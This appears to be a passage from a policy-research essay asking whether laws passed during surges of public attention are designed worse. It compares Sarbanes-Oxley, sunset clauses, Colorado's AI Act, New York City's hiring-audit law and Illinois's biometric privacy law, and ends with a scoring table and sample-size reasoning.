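Quiet periods have produced bad financial laws too. In December 2000, Congress passed a large spending package that included a bill exempting most privately traded derivatives from regulation, and few voters noticed. The official inquiry into the 2008 crisis later called that law a turning point on the way to the crash, although several members of the inquiry dissented from its report. One example can't show that laws passed in quiet periods are worse, but critics of laws passed after crises seldom compare the two groups, which they need to do to support their case.

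### The dispute over Sarbanes-Oxley

Critics of hasty legislation most often cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Romano's 2024 study leaves it out because the act applies to companies in general, not specifically to banks. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts, and in June 2002 the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud. A month later, the House passed the final bill by 423 votes to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0.

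The Act set up a board to oversee auditors and made chief executives certify their companies' accounts. It barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, banned most company loans to executives, and required the directors who supervise the audit to be independent. Section 404, its most expensive provision, requires companies to assess their own financial controls each year and, in many cases, to have an auditor check them.

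In a 2005 article, Romano called the result "quack corporate governance". She reviewed earlier research on whether several of these requirements prevented fraud or improved company performance. Most studies found no benefit, and Congress had paid little attention to them. She also argued that the requirements were old ideas whose supporters had been waiting for a chance to pass them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, had tried to restrict auditors' consulting work in 2000. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she described such measures as "off-the-rack solutions" that often fit the problem badly.

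This is close to Kingdon's account of policy entrepreneurs, but much less favourable. We can't tell from age alone whether a proposal that has waited for years has been carefully rewritten or was simply written for another problem.

In 2014, more than ten years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took effect, John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed over 120 studies of it. They reported that its direct costs were substantial and fell hardest on smaller companies, but had declined over time. The quality of financial reporting seemed to have improved, although the evidence on whether the Act was the cause was weak. They found the research inconclusive on whether the Act had discouraged companies from taking risks or listing their shares in the United States, and on whether its benefits outweighed its costs.

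That review weakens the strongest version of Romano's charge, since the law did not turn out to be an obvious disaster, but it doesn't refute her. She asked whether Congress had good evidence in 2002, and a law can turn out well even if legislators were guessing. Coates and Srinivasan studied what happened afterwards, when accounting practice, share prices and enforcement were all changing at once. None of them could know what law Congress would have written in a calmer year, or whether it would have written one at all.

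The two sides also interpret the Act's survival differently. Coates and Srinivasan noted that it had remained almost intact despite severe criticism, which might mean people had come to accept it. Romano argues that financial laws survive because repeal is hard and large firms benefit from rules that smaller rivals struggle to afford. She quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, who said burdensome regulation "acts as a bit of a moat around our business".

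### What later amendments can reveal

When researchers can't directly measure how well a law works, they can count how often legislators change it, on the assumption that a well-made law needs fewer changes. The Legislative Stability Index, which researchers developed using Hungarian laws, counts the places in a law's text that parliament amends before the next election. A higher score means a less stable law, despite the index's name. A 1990 law on funding vocational training scored 1, while a 1996 law on income tax scored 34 because parliament changed it in 34 places within a year.

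An analysis by the index's creators covered 738 laws passed between 1990 and 2014. The time between a bill's introduction and its adoption made no significant difference to the number of amendments, so by this measure haste did no visible harm. Laws that needed a two-thirds majority had fewer amendments, and longer laws had more. The finding on length might count against crisis laws if von Laer is right that they are longer. But a longer law also has more places to amend, so it would have more amendments even if the number of mistakes per page stayed the same.

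The index has two other weaknesses. The analysis left out laws with no amendments in the same term, which are presumably some of the best-made ones. Laws passed late in a term also have less time to accumulate amendments. Suppose one law takes effect six months into a four-year term and parliament amends it twice, while another takes effect six months before the end and parliament amends it once. The first scores 2 and the second scores 1, but the first had about 0.6 amendments per year and the second had 2.

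Brenner and Fazekas (2021), in *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?*, dealt with the timing problem by using event history analysis, which estimates how likely a law is to be amended in each month of its life. They studied more than 2,500 laws passed in France, Hungary, Italy and Britain between 2006 and 2012. In simplified form, their model is

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βA + γX)

h(t) is the rate of amendment when a law is t months old, h₀(t) is the baseline rate at that age, A is 1 if the government published an impact assessment beforehand and 0 if not, and X stands for other factors, such as the law's length. An impact assessment is a formal study of a proposed law's likely effects, and often includes consultation with the people it would affect. The number e^β, called the hazard ratio, shows how the rate differs between laws with and without one. For first amendments it was between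 0.58 and 0.68, so laws with an assessment had a rate 32 to 42 per cent lower.

The details complicate this apparent support for careful preparation. Brenner and Fazekas also estimated rates of repeated amendment before and after a change in the government's political leaning. Multiplying their hazard ratios gives the following rates, where the rate for an unassessed law before any such change is set at 1.

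| | Same political leaning | Changed political leaning |
|---|---|---|
| No impact assessment | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Impact assessment | 0.95 | 0.69 |

While the government's leaning stayed the same, the rate for assessed laws was only 5 per cent lower, which could be chance. After the leaning changed, it was 47 per cent lower. If assessments mainly prevented mistakes, they should also help under the original government, which would have to correct its own errors. The pattern better fits the idea that assessments protect a law from its political opponents. Governments may also be more likely to assess technical laws that their successors don't want to change.

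Governments may exempt emergency measures from assessment, so the unassessed group probably contains more hurried laws. Some of the difference between the groups could come from haste and some from the kinds of subject that produce emergencies. Brenner and Fazekas can't separate these from the effect of the assessment, and they don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

A law may be amended for at least three reasons. Parliament seems to have been correcting an error in 1997, when it let courts spare dogs that posed no danger, because Britain's 1991 dog law had required them to order the destruction of certain dogs. In 2023, after a series of fatal attacks, the government added the XL bully, a type hardly known in Britain in 1991, which looks more like a response to new facts. An amendment can also mean that a new government wants something different, as the higher rate of amendment after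 changes in political leaning suggests.

Researchers can partly separate these by reading each amendment and recording who passed it, how soon, and what reason they gave. But legislators rarely admit mistakes, and a government that weakens a law under pressure from business will usually call the change a correction. A law with no amendments is just as hard to interpret, because it may work well, nobody may be enforcing it, or its critics may lack the votes to change it.

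### Do sunset clauses and other safeguards help?

If legislators have to act before they know enough, they could make the law temporary. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Jacob Gersen's 2007 article *Temporary Legislation* defended this approach, especially for newly recognised risks. A legislature knows least about such a risk when it first acts, and a temporary law limits the harm from a mistake. By the time the law expires, there should be evidence on how it worked. Romano (2015) named a similar remedy in the title of her Oxford lectures, "Sunsetting the Iron Law of Financial Regulation".

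A sunset clause also means that a law's supporters must win a vote to renew it, whereas a permanent law stays in force unless its opponents win a vote to repeal it. This is a serious objection if the law responded to a surge in attention, because it may expire in a lull. In Kahn's data, the New York Times had stopped writing about each environmental disaster within about three years. A law passed after such a disaster with a three-year sunset clause would come up for renewal when the coverage had ended and the public may have forgotten why the law was passed.

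A sunset clause may favour laws with organised supporters over laws that benefit a wide public, regardless of which work better. The US Congress passed a ban on assault weapons in 1994, after several mass shootings, with a ten-year limit. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal to another bill, but then rejected the whole bill. The ban lapsed that September, although polls showed majority support for it. Congress also created a temporary terrorism insurance programme in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and renewed it in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. Insurers and property owners wanted the programme to continue and followed each deadline closely.

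Legislators can also extend an expiring law without really reconsidering it. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded government surveillance, within seven weeks of the 2001 attacks and set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The expiry date was more useful for one of the other two, which the government had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. That provision was due to expire in June 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme, and Congress used the renewal to end bulk collection. The deadline gave reformers leverage, but they probably needed the revelations as well.

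Frequent deadlines also cause problems. *Legislating crisis* (Kamin 2017) describes how the US Congress schedules unwelcome events, such as automatic spending cuts, to force itself to act later. This has led to a series of budget crises that damaged the economy and federal agencies. Companies may also put off spending money to comply with a rule that could soon disappear, so a temporary law might not be a fair test of the rule.

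A review date avoids some of these problems because the law stays in force while legislators examine it, but they can ignore the findings. Brenner and Fazekas note that most countries lack an effective way to monitor laws after they pass. A stronger review clause would require the government to publish data on agreed measures and the legislature to vote by a certain date, with the existing law continuing if the vote fails. This would prevent the law from expiring during a lull in public attention, but it would also make a bad law easier to keep.

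Legislators can also leave the detail to regulators, who can write it when more is known. In the banking laws, the index of regulators' freedom was almost twice as high for crisis laws as for the others, but with so few laws the difference was not statistically significant. Sarbanes-Oxley is a reasonable argument for delegation. After companies complained about the cost of section 404, the new audit board replaced its original standard with a more flexible one in 2007, without waiting for Congress. But delegated rules usually attract less publicity than the law itself, so if Culpepper is right, business will have more influence over them.

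Consultation before a law passes takes time that legislators in a crisis feel they don't have. More time in parliament doesn't seem to be a substitute for consultation. In Brenner and Fazekas's data, laws that spent longer in parliament were amended slightly more often, if there was any difference, perhaps because they were more controversial to begin with.

Much of the consultation can take place before the shock. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for 14 years when the Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989, and it passed a law in August 1990. Preparation alone is not enough, though, because the supporters of Sarbanes-Oxley also had old proposals. The oil-spill bills dealt with the kind of accident that then occurred, whereas Romano complained that nobody had shown that Sarbanes-Oxley's remedies would have prevented a collapse like Enron's.

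## Are AI laws passed during surges worse designed?

The AI laws old enough to judge don't show that surges produce worse laws, but too few of them passed during a surge to rule it out. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 looks like a hasty mistake, since the state replaced it before anyone had to comply with it. But New York City's law on hiring software has also worked badly, even though the council considered it for twenty months in a quiet period.

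### What counts as a badly designed law?

People who want strict AI laws and people who want none will disagree about which laws are good, but they could still agree on some facts about how a law turned out.

| Criterion | What to check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Clear definitions | Whether companies, officials and judges can tell whom the law covers | A clear definition can cover the wrong systems |
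| Time for consultation | How long people had to comment on the text before the vote | Much of the discussion may come before the bill, and legislators can ignore it |
| Stability before the application date | Whether legislators postponed or weakened the duties first | Lobbying or a change of government can cause this as easily as bad drafting |
| Survival in court | Whether a judge blocked the law or struck it down | A law that asks for little gives nobody a reason to sue |
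| Compliance | How many of the organisations covered do what the law requires | Compliance is high when the duties are trivial |
| Enforcement | Investigations, penalties and lawsuits | Few cases can mean that everyone complies or that nobody is checking |

Unlike the other measures of design quality, consultation may be a cause of good design rather than a result of it. Counting it as part of a law's quality would make hurried laws score worse by definition. Consultation can also be thorough without teaching legislators much about the harm they want to prevent. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found in *Regulating AI* that 31 US states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 had published reports. The reports gave AI's benefits more weight than its risks, and most of their discussion of risks was brief and unspecific.

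A law can also meet all six criteria but address the wrong problem. Suppose a city requires employers to test whether their hiring software favours men over women, and every employer complies. If the software's real fault is that it can't tell good applicants from bad ones, it could reject people almost at random and still pass the test.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 was the first broad American state law on discrimination by AI. It covered "high-risk" systems, those that make or substantially influence important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and medical care. Developers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a deployer was presumed to have taken such care if it ran a risk-management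 programme, completed impact assessments, reviewed each system every year, and let people correct wrong data and appeal against decisions.

Senator Robert Rodriguez, the majority leader, introduced the bill on 10 April 2024. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024) shows that a committee replaced everything below the enacting clause two weeks later. The Senate passed the new text 23 to 11 on 3 May. On 8 May, the last day of the session, the House amended the bill again and passed it 41 to 22, and the Senate accepted the changes 28 to 7. These final votes came 28 days after the bill was introduced and 14 days after the committee rewrote it.

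The ideas in the bill predated it and came from a bipartisan group of about 30 state lawmakers, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections*. Rodriguez had worked with a Connecticut senator on identical bills for both states until Connecticut's governor threatened a veto, which left Colorado to act first on its own.

Few with a stake in the Colorado bill seem to have been happy with it. The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) reports that Governor Jared Polis's administration wanted a task force instead, while the attorney general's office thought the bill had too few safeguards. The Colorado AFL-CIO, a union federation, testified against the bill, according to hearing records from the Colorado General Assembly (2024).

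Polis signed the bill on 17 May but warned of a "complex compliance regime" and asked for changes before it took effect. The first draft would have taken effect in July 2025, according to DataGuidance's *Colorado* (2024), but legislators had already moved the date to February 2026. A week after the signing, business groups complained in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) that legislators had not addressed the great majority of their concerns. On 13 June Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez himself promised to revise the law. They planned to narrow its definition of AI, focus on developers instead of smaller companies that use AI, and replace advance disclosure with investigations after the fact.

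That promise, made 27 days after the signing, is the best evidence that haste did some damage, because legislators don't usually announce so soon that a law needs a new definition of its main subject.

The revision took two years. A bill to amend the Act failed in May 2025, and in August legislators postponed the Act to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing in part that the Act compelled speech and was unconstitutionally vague (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The federal Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, and three days later a magistrate suspended enforcement. National Law Review reports that xAI and Colorado's attorney general asked for the suspension together, though some accounts describe it as a court blocking the law. No judge has ruled on whether the Act was constitutional.

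Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May 2026, and Polis signed it 13 days later, on 14 May. The original had taken 37 days. The state's non-partisan analysts called their cost estimate preliminary "due to time constraints" (Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026)). Yet the House passed the bill 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1. Much of the negotiation had happened beforehand, since the bill reflected the advice of a working group that Polis had convened the previous autumn (McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026)). The number of days a bill spends in a legislature is therefore a poor measure of how much consultation it had.

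The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must document their systems, and deployers must tell people when a system is involved and explain decisions that go against them. People can correct false data and ask for a human to reconsider. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation before suing.

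Some of this narrowing had little to do with how legislators wrote the original law, since a more carefully drafted one would still have faced President Trump and Governor Polis. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's agreement to delay its own Act. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the replacement removes many of the provisions xAI had challenged, and that Polis had supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

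By December 2026 no company had had to comply with the 2024 Act. Its replacement is due to apply from 1 January 2027, but according to LawFuel, the suspension agreed in xAI's case covers it too. Colorado published an interim version of its draft rules in October and was still revising them. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The state instead offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

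### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 had a much slower start. A council member introduced it in February 2020 and the council passed it in November 2021, both probably during a lull in public attention. Employers that use automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions must pay for an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The law was due to apply from 1 January 2023, but the city postponed enforcement twice while it wrote the rules and began enforcing it on 5 July.

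The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. The audits also don't have to cover age or disability.

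The definition of a covered tool caused more trouble. The law applies to software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules narrowed this to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. An employer whose managers look at a score alongside a CV can decide that the law doesn't cover its software, and outsiders can't easily check.

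In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (about 5 per cent) and 13 notices to candidates (about 3 per cent). The compliance rate can't be calculated from these figures, because an employer without an audit may be breaking the law, may use no such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. That could mean the tools are fair, or that employers with worse results found reasons not to publish.

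In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff found 17 instances of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, where the city's agency had found one (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)). Applicants often don't know when AI has screened them, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An agency that waits for complaints will therefore hear about few of the violations.

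Even employers who want to comply get limited guidance. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) finds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) raise further problems with data reliability and the choice of demographic groups. Their company sells auditing software, so it gains from more demanding rules.

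Haste can't explain much of this. The council had twenty months, and the agency had another year and a half to write rules. The main weakness is that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

### Illinois's biometric privacy law

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, when AI was seldom in the news. Pay By Touch, which let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, had gone bankrupt, and legislators worried about what would happen to its customers' data. Both chambers approved the bill without opposition, and it took effect when the governor signed it on 3 October. The act requires companies to get a person's written consent before collecting a fingerprint or face scan. If they don't, the person can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one.

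Hardly anyone sued under the law for about seven years, but it has since had more effect than most privacy laws. Lawyers discovered that it covered photo-tagging software and the fingerprint clocks that many employers use to record working hours. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court ruled that people could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself, and companies went on to face well over a thousand suits. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one. In a 2022 settlement, the facial recognition company Clearview AI agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States.

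The Act did not make clear whether a company that scans the same finger every day violates it once or with every scan. In 2023 the court ruled by four votes to three that each scan was a separate violation. The defendant, the restaurant chain White Castle, estimated that it could owe $17 billion to as many as 9,500 employees, or about $1.8 million each. The court noted that judges could award less and invited the legislature to clarify the law. In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to a single award for repeated scans by the same method. At $5,000 per person, awards to 9,500 employees would total $47.5 million, less than 0.3% of White Castle's estimate.

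Illinois legislators did not pass their 2008 bill in a panic, but they left a gap in it worth billions of dollars. More public debate might have exposed the gap, because employers' lawyers would have had more reason to read the bill.

### Circular definitions in AI bills

Researchers can examine a bill's wording as soon as it is introduced, rather than waiting years for laws to fail. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) collected 1,804 AI bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025 for *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a report from Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Of these bills, 240 were in Congress and the rest were in the states and Washington, D.C.

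A bill's definitions can be mapped as a network. Each defined term is a point, and an arrow runs from one term to another if the definition of the first uses the second. If following the arrows from a term leads back to that term, the definitions are circular. In the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in Congress, the definition of "process" uses "personal data", which uses "de-identified data", which uses "process".

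Deleting a phrase would fix that circular definition, and the report treats the flaw as minor. An older circular definition did more damage. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 defines a consumer report partly as information from a consumer reporting agency, and a consumer reporting agency partly as a business that supplies consumer reports. Data brokers have used this to argue that parts of the law don't apply to them. The law has still been in force for more than half a century, so a circular definition can weaken a law without ruining it.

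The number of arrows is also informative. In the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, another bill in Congress, 36 of the other 59 definitions use the word "individual", so a mistake in the definition of "individual" would affect many of the others. The definition of "clear and conspicuous" uses no other defined term, which may mean it is vague.

To test whether bills from a surge are worse drafted, researchers could sort the bills in these data by month, using the dates of events in each bill's history. But the sample starts in January 2023, when the ChatGPT surge had already begun, and contains nothing from the probable lull before it. It also keeps only the latest version of each bill, so a bill from March 2023 that legislators rewrote a year later would count as a surge bill with wording from after the surge. Pham and colleagues drew the networks for single bills as demonstrations, so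 nobody yet has a count of circular definitions across all 1,804 bills.

Length would also distort such a count. A bill with 10 defined terms has 45 pairs of terms that could refer to each other, while one with 60 terms has 1,770. If each pair had a 0.1 per cent chance of being circular, independently of the others, the chance of at least one circular pair would be

1 − 0.999⁴⁵ ≈ 4% for the short bill, and 1 − 0.999¹⁷⁷⁰ ≈ 83% for the long one.

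If surges produce longer bills, as crises seem to in the US Congress, they would also produce more circular definitions, even with equally careful drafting. Copying is another problem, because a mistake in a model bill would turn up in every copy, however much attention AI was getting when each was introduced. The report found 12 bills that closely resembled a model bill from a civil rights group, 9 that resembled one reportedly promoted by the software company Workday, and 4 that resembled one from the American Legislative Exchange Council.

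If researchers had the earlier versions of each bill and a sample going back to about 2019, they could compare bills from surges with bills of similar length on the same subject from lulls. This would test how well the bills were drafted, though it couldn't show how the laws worked afterwards.

### Twelve sets of rules compared

The table scores rules from many countries by how they have turned out. A score of 2 means the main duties applied on time, no court has blocked them, and there is some evidence of compliance or enforcement. A score of 1 means the rules survive, but an important part had to be postponed, repaired or supplemented. A score of 0 means legislators replaced the rules, a court struck them down, or they largely don't work. A dash means the main duties have applied for less than a year. The EU's AI Act has two rows because its parts have different histories.

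| Rules | Attention at first text | Attention at decisive vote | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois biometric law, 2008 | No surge on record | No surge on record | 1 | Widely enforced, but damages needed repair |
| New York City Local Law 144, 2021 | Probable lull | Probable lull | 0 | Late start, few published audits, weak enforcement |
| China's deep synthesis rules, 2022 | Probable lull | Unclassified | 1 | On time, but labelling needed a second rule |
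| China's generative AI measures, 2023 | Surge | Around the end of the surge | 2 | On time, with some enforcement |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Probable lull | Unclassified | 1 | Postponed by at least a year |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Probable lull, then rewritten around the end of the surge | Unclassified | 2 | On time, and most large developers signed the code |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | Unclassified | Possible surge | 0 | Replaced before it applied |
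| California's AB 2839 on election deepfakes, 2024 | Unclassified | Unclassified | 0 | Struck down in court |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Probable lull | Unclassified | – | No fines until at least 2027 |
| Take It Down Act | Unclassified | Unclassified | – | Removal duty began in May 2026 |
| California's SB 243 on chatbots | Unconfirmed surge | Unclassified | – | In force since January 2026 |
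| California's SB 53 on frontier models | Unclassified | Unclassified | – | In force since January 2026 |

AB 2839 was one of the three election bills that Governor Newsom signed together in September 2024. It restricted deceptive AI-made material about candidates and elections. A federal judge blocked most of it about two weeks later and struck it down in 2025 for violating free speech.

Only China's generative AI measures have both dates in or near a confirmed surge, and they score 2. Local Law 144, which scores 0, was considered and passed entirely during a probable lull. Colorado's vote came in the month when technology outlets' coverage was highest, which fits the claim that surges produce worse-designed laws, but the state's legislature finishes in early May every year, so the calendar may explain the timing.

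These scores involve judgement. Someone who cares most about clear drafting might give the Illinois law 0, and someone who cares most about results might give it 2. The dates for China and South Korea rely mainly on English-language coverage. China's rules have an advantage in the table because Chinese courts can't strike down a ministry's rule as American courts can strike down a statute.

### Other explanations for the scores

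Breadth doesn't explain every failure, since Local Law 144 and AB 2839 are among the narrowest rules in the table and both score 0. Broad laws might still fail more often than narrow ones because more people can object to them. Legislators postponed Colorado's Act and the EU's high-risk rules, which are both broad.

Whom the rules bind may be a better predictor. The three sets of rules aimed mainly at companies that supply AI score 2, 2 and 1. The five that bind users of AI, either mainly or alongside suppliers, score 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. These users include employers, lenders and people who post videos. Users far outnumber suppliers, are harder to inspect and are spread across every industry. This pattern emerged only after the scoring, so the same table can't confirm it.

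The age of a text explains little here, since the EU postponed the older part of its AI Act and not the newer part. Colorado's Act is harder to classify because its ideas were older than its text. Legislators had discussed the approach with colleagues from other states, but the version they passed was two weeks old when the last amendments arrived. A researcher would have to decide whether the age of the ideas or the age of the text matters, and new texts based on old ideas may be quite common in surges.

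Strict laws attract more lobbying, which could make them look badly designed. Colorado's replacement law kept the duties to inform people but dropped most of the costly ones, and opposition in the legislature almost disappeared. Under these criteria, a law that required nothing would rate very well. But lobbyists don't always win. The Illinois Act kept its provision for private lawsuits for sixteen years, despite repeated attempts by businesses to weaken it.

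Four of the eight scored sets of rules began to apply more than a year after becoming law, and legislators or officials postponed three of them. The other four applied within two months, and none were postponed. Most people would call a long delay good design, because it gives companies time to prepare and regulators time to write guidance. But it also gives opponents more time to campaign against the law, so measuring stability before the application date favours laws that apply soon after they pass.

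Recent laws have had less time to fail. If every law had a 10 per cent chance of serious trouble each year, 10 per cent would have had trouble after one year and about 81 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁶) after sixteen. The Illinois law would have looked untested in 2012 and disastrous in early 2023. Most laws voted on during or after the ChatGPT surge are young, so simply comparing them with older laws makes them look better than they may turn out to be. It would be fairer to judge every law at the same age, say three years after its duties began, but most laws in the table aren't old enough.

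The small sample is a bigger obstacle than any of this. Only four scored sets of rules have a decisive vote classified as falling in a surge, a possible surge, or a quiet period. Even if the two from quiet periods had both scored higher than the other two, that would happen by chance one time in six.

Suppose that 30 per cent of laws passed in lulls fail and 50 per cent of laws passed in surges do. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher needs roughly

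n = 7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

laws in each group. Even that assumes that someone picked the laws without knowing how they had turned out. Colorado's Act, Local Law 144 and the Illinois law are in the table partly because their troubles made them famous, while a modest law that quietly does its job is easy to overlook.
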